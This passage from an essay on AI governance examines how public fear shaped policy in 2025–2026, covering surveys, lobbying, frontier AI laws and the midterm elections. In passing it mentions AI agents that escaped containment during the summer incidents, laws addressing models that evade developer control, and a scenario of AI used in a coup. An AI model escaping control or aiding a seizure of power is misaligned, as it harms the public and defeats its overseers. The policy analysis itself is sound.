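A survey of local officials has a similar limit. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

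These officials share some of the public's fears about power. Across the two surveys, 83% expected more surveillance, 53% expected threats to American democracy, and 58% thought stronger antitrust rules would help. But the surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that year, or show whether officials were responding to voters or to the same news voters saw. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them.

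A better test would be to tell a random half of legislators what their own voters think and then compare how the two halves vote. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson did this in New Mexico with a proposal on state spending. They reported in 2011 that legislators who were told their constituents' views were more likely to vote in line with them. A similar experiment on AI could show whether public fear changes how legislators vote, and not only what they read.

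### Experts and companies

Legislators who feel poorly informed need advice, which gives influence to whoever can supply it. After the summer's incidents, the legal research organisation LawAI and a Washington think tank held a briefing on how AI agents had escaped containment. A member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity gave the keynote, and a policy manager from Hugging Face explained the technical details. Briefings like this can bring an incident to Congress's attention whether or not voters are worried about it.

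*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and the money is concentrated in a few firms. Public anxiety can increase this risk if lawmakers hurry to act and turn to the dominant companies for advice.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that an AI regulator would also face pressure from teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies whose work AI threatens. If these groups captured the regulator, its rules could protect established professions from AI instead of protecting AI companies from rivals.

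A company can also capture policy by preventing rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the outcomes that worried the experts most included weak regulation or none. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues get onto the agenda, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten described influence through academic research, which companies can fund. Interviews like these can reveal channels of influence, but they can't show how often a company changed a law, because that requires knowing what legislators would have done without the lobbying.

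Public concern may have kept frontier AI regulation on the agenda in California, but a report by experts better explains the form the law took. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after strong opposition from much of the industry. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and that September he signed a new, less strict bill by Wiener that mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

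### What the laws cover

Lawmakers can respond to public fear with a law that doesn't address what people are afraid of. The table shows how far the main rules deal with concentration of power.

| Rules | Force | Concentration of power | Provisions that might limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Binding | Not named, but limited indirectly | Reports on risks from a company's internal use of AI, protection for whistleblowers, and plans for public computing |
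| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Not named, but limited indirectly | Published safety plans, incident reports and a state office that oversees developers |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Not named, but limited indirectly | Developers of the most capable models must assess risks to "society as a whole" |
| EU code of practice for those models (2025) | Voluntary | Named as an example of a risk | Developers must always assess loss of control and harmful manipulation |
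| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Voluntary | Absent from the reported commitments | An outside auditor and a board committee |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York's amended law largely follows California's.

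The last of these covers part of the fear of an AI takeover, but it fits an AI-enabled coup badly. In Forethought's story about Nathan Reeves, the AI obeys the person in charge, so it hasn't evaded anyone's control. If the soldiers give up without a fight, nobody dies. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and Reeves runs an official government project until the day of the coup. A state law about companies can do little to stop a head of state.

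Some of the law's less dramatic provisions might help more. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. This gives outsiders some information about systems the public can't use, where a secret loyalty would start. The law also protects employees from losing their jobs for reporting certain dangers. A public computing cluster, if the state pays for it, would give universities and small companies an alternative to the large cloud providers.

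The European code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, comes closest to naming the fear. It lists concentration of power as an example of a risk that developers should consider. The requirement for loss of control is much stronger, since every signatory must assess that risk for its most capable models. Meta declined to sign the code. The AI Act itself also excludes systems that governments use only for defence or national security, including those of the armies on which a coup would depend.

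Someone who supports a frontier AI law because they fear a dictator would get fewer safeguards from it than someone who fears a cyberattack. This doesn't show that legislators ignored the public. Deaths and financial losses are easier to forecast and to write into law than a loss of political control. Antitrust law and constitutional limits on government also restrain power, though they don't mention AI.

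The fears of summer 2026 came too late to prompt these laws. By the end of 2025, the European and California rules were in place and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. Those fears could have influenced only later changes and the White House Accord.

### From the July break-in to the accord

The events of 2026 offer the best chance so far to see how fear, elite opinion and policy change within a few months. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and independent investigators published their reports on 26 August. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators within AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's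 commitment to admit evaluators.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll ended eight days later. The Straits Times reports that by then 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. The 55% who favoured a slowdown may have been agreeing with the executives, so the companies may have influenced the public instead of the other way round. An earlier poll with the same question would help to settle this. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but the margin of error was three points, so the rise may be due to chance.

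Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would help China. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court.

The accord has several possible explanations. A president facing an election might have wanted to reassure voters without restricting an industry he supports. The companies might have wanted to prevent a binding law, or to make sure that competitors accepted the same burdens. The incidents might also have alarmed officials directly. The order of events doesn't show which of these explanations are right, and there is no other accord to compare this one with.

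### The November elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links the result partly to opposition to AI data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Scott Wiener won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

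It is harder to tell how many votes AI changed. The pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm works for Republicans, found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet in the NBC exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

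The form of the question may explain the difference. Voters who have to choose one reason will probably pick the cost of living, while those who rate each issue separately can call several crucial. Voters may also see a data centre as a local planning dispute rather than an AI issue.

Republicans had many other problems. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections and that voters were angry about rising prices and the war in Iran. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). This correlation doesn't show that opposition to data centres changed votes, because some of these people may have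 turned against data centres after Trump and his party supported them.

Campaign money is mixed evidence of industry influence. AI companies and their investors backed opposing networks, which mainly disagreed over whether a federal law should override state AI laws (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

| Network | Aim | Spending | Congressional candidates who won |
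|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, with backing from Anthropic | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future, with backing from Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% compared with 59%), but it gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. The side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). That count combines two industries, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI money alone.

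The clearest victory for the light-regulation network came in a June primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to support him. But Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit. The network also spent $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

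### Jobs, data centres and children

Politicians responded most visibly to opposition to data centres. Mills reports that supporters of limits won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Texas governor Greg Abbott had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but announced a halt to new permits as opposition grew. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called the halt a pretence and promised a moratorium. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, some permits had continued despite the halt.

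Abbott's reversal is good evidence that public pressure can change what a politician does. But most people's stated objections to data centres had little to do with domination. In the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% said they distrusted AI or its industry. Quinnipiac found similar objections in March, mainly to electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*).

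Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* shows how separate opposition to local data centres is from demand for AI regulation. Between its two surveys, opposition to the centres rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain, while demand for regulation barely changed. If one general fear of AI were driving both, they should have moved more closely together.

Concerns about jobs and children also compete strongly with the fear of AI domination. In the same survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, 61% on children's safety online and 69% on privacy. Several successful candidates also spoke about familiar harms. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, promised to regulate chatbots, and Ben McAdams of Utah warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Rules on these subjects could be useful and popular without making it any harder to use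 AI to seize control of a country.

Still, some voters may connect these worries with power. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek event that people felt they had less and less control over a world that was changing too fast, rather than anger about one particular thing AI had done. That resembles the fear of gradual disempowerment more than the fear of a coup. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wants the new majority to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas for technology executives (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Congress can issue subpoenas without passing a new law, so public anger may have its first effect through hearings.

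Legislation will be harder. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto it, so opponents have to win at only one stage to stop it. Trump has not retreated on data centres, and days after the election he threatened to penalise American companies that build them abroad.

The industry also has its own reasons to want a federal law. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, although its president had already given $25 million to a network that wanted light regulation. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would fit both positions. Such a law might appeal to voters too. In Annenberg's first survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on AI regulation and 15% preferred the states. Those answers don't show how strict people wanted the federal rules to be, so supporters of a strong national law and supporters of a weak one that overrides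 California's could both claim public support.
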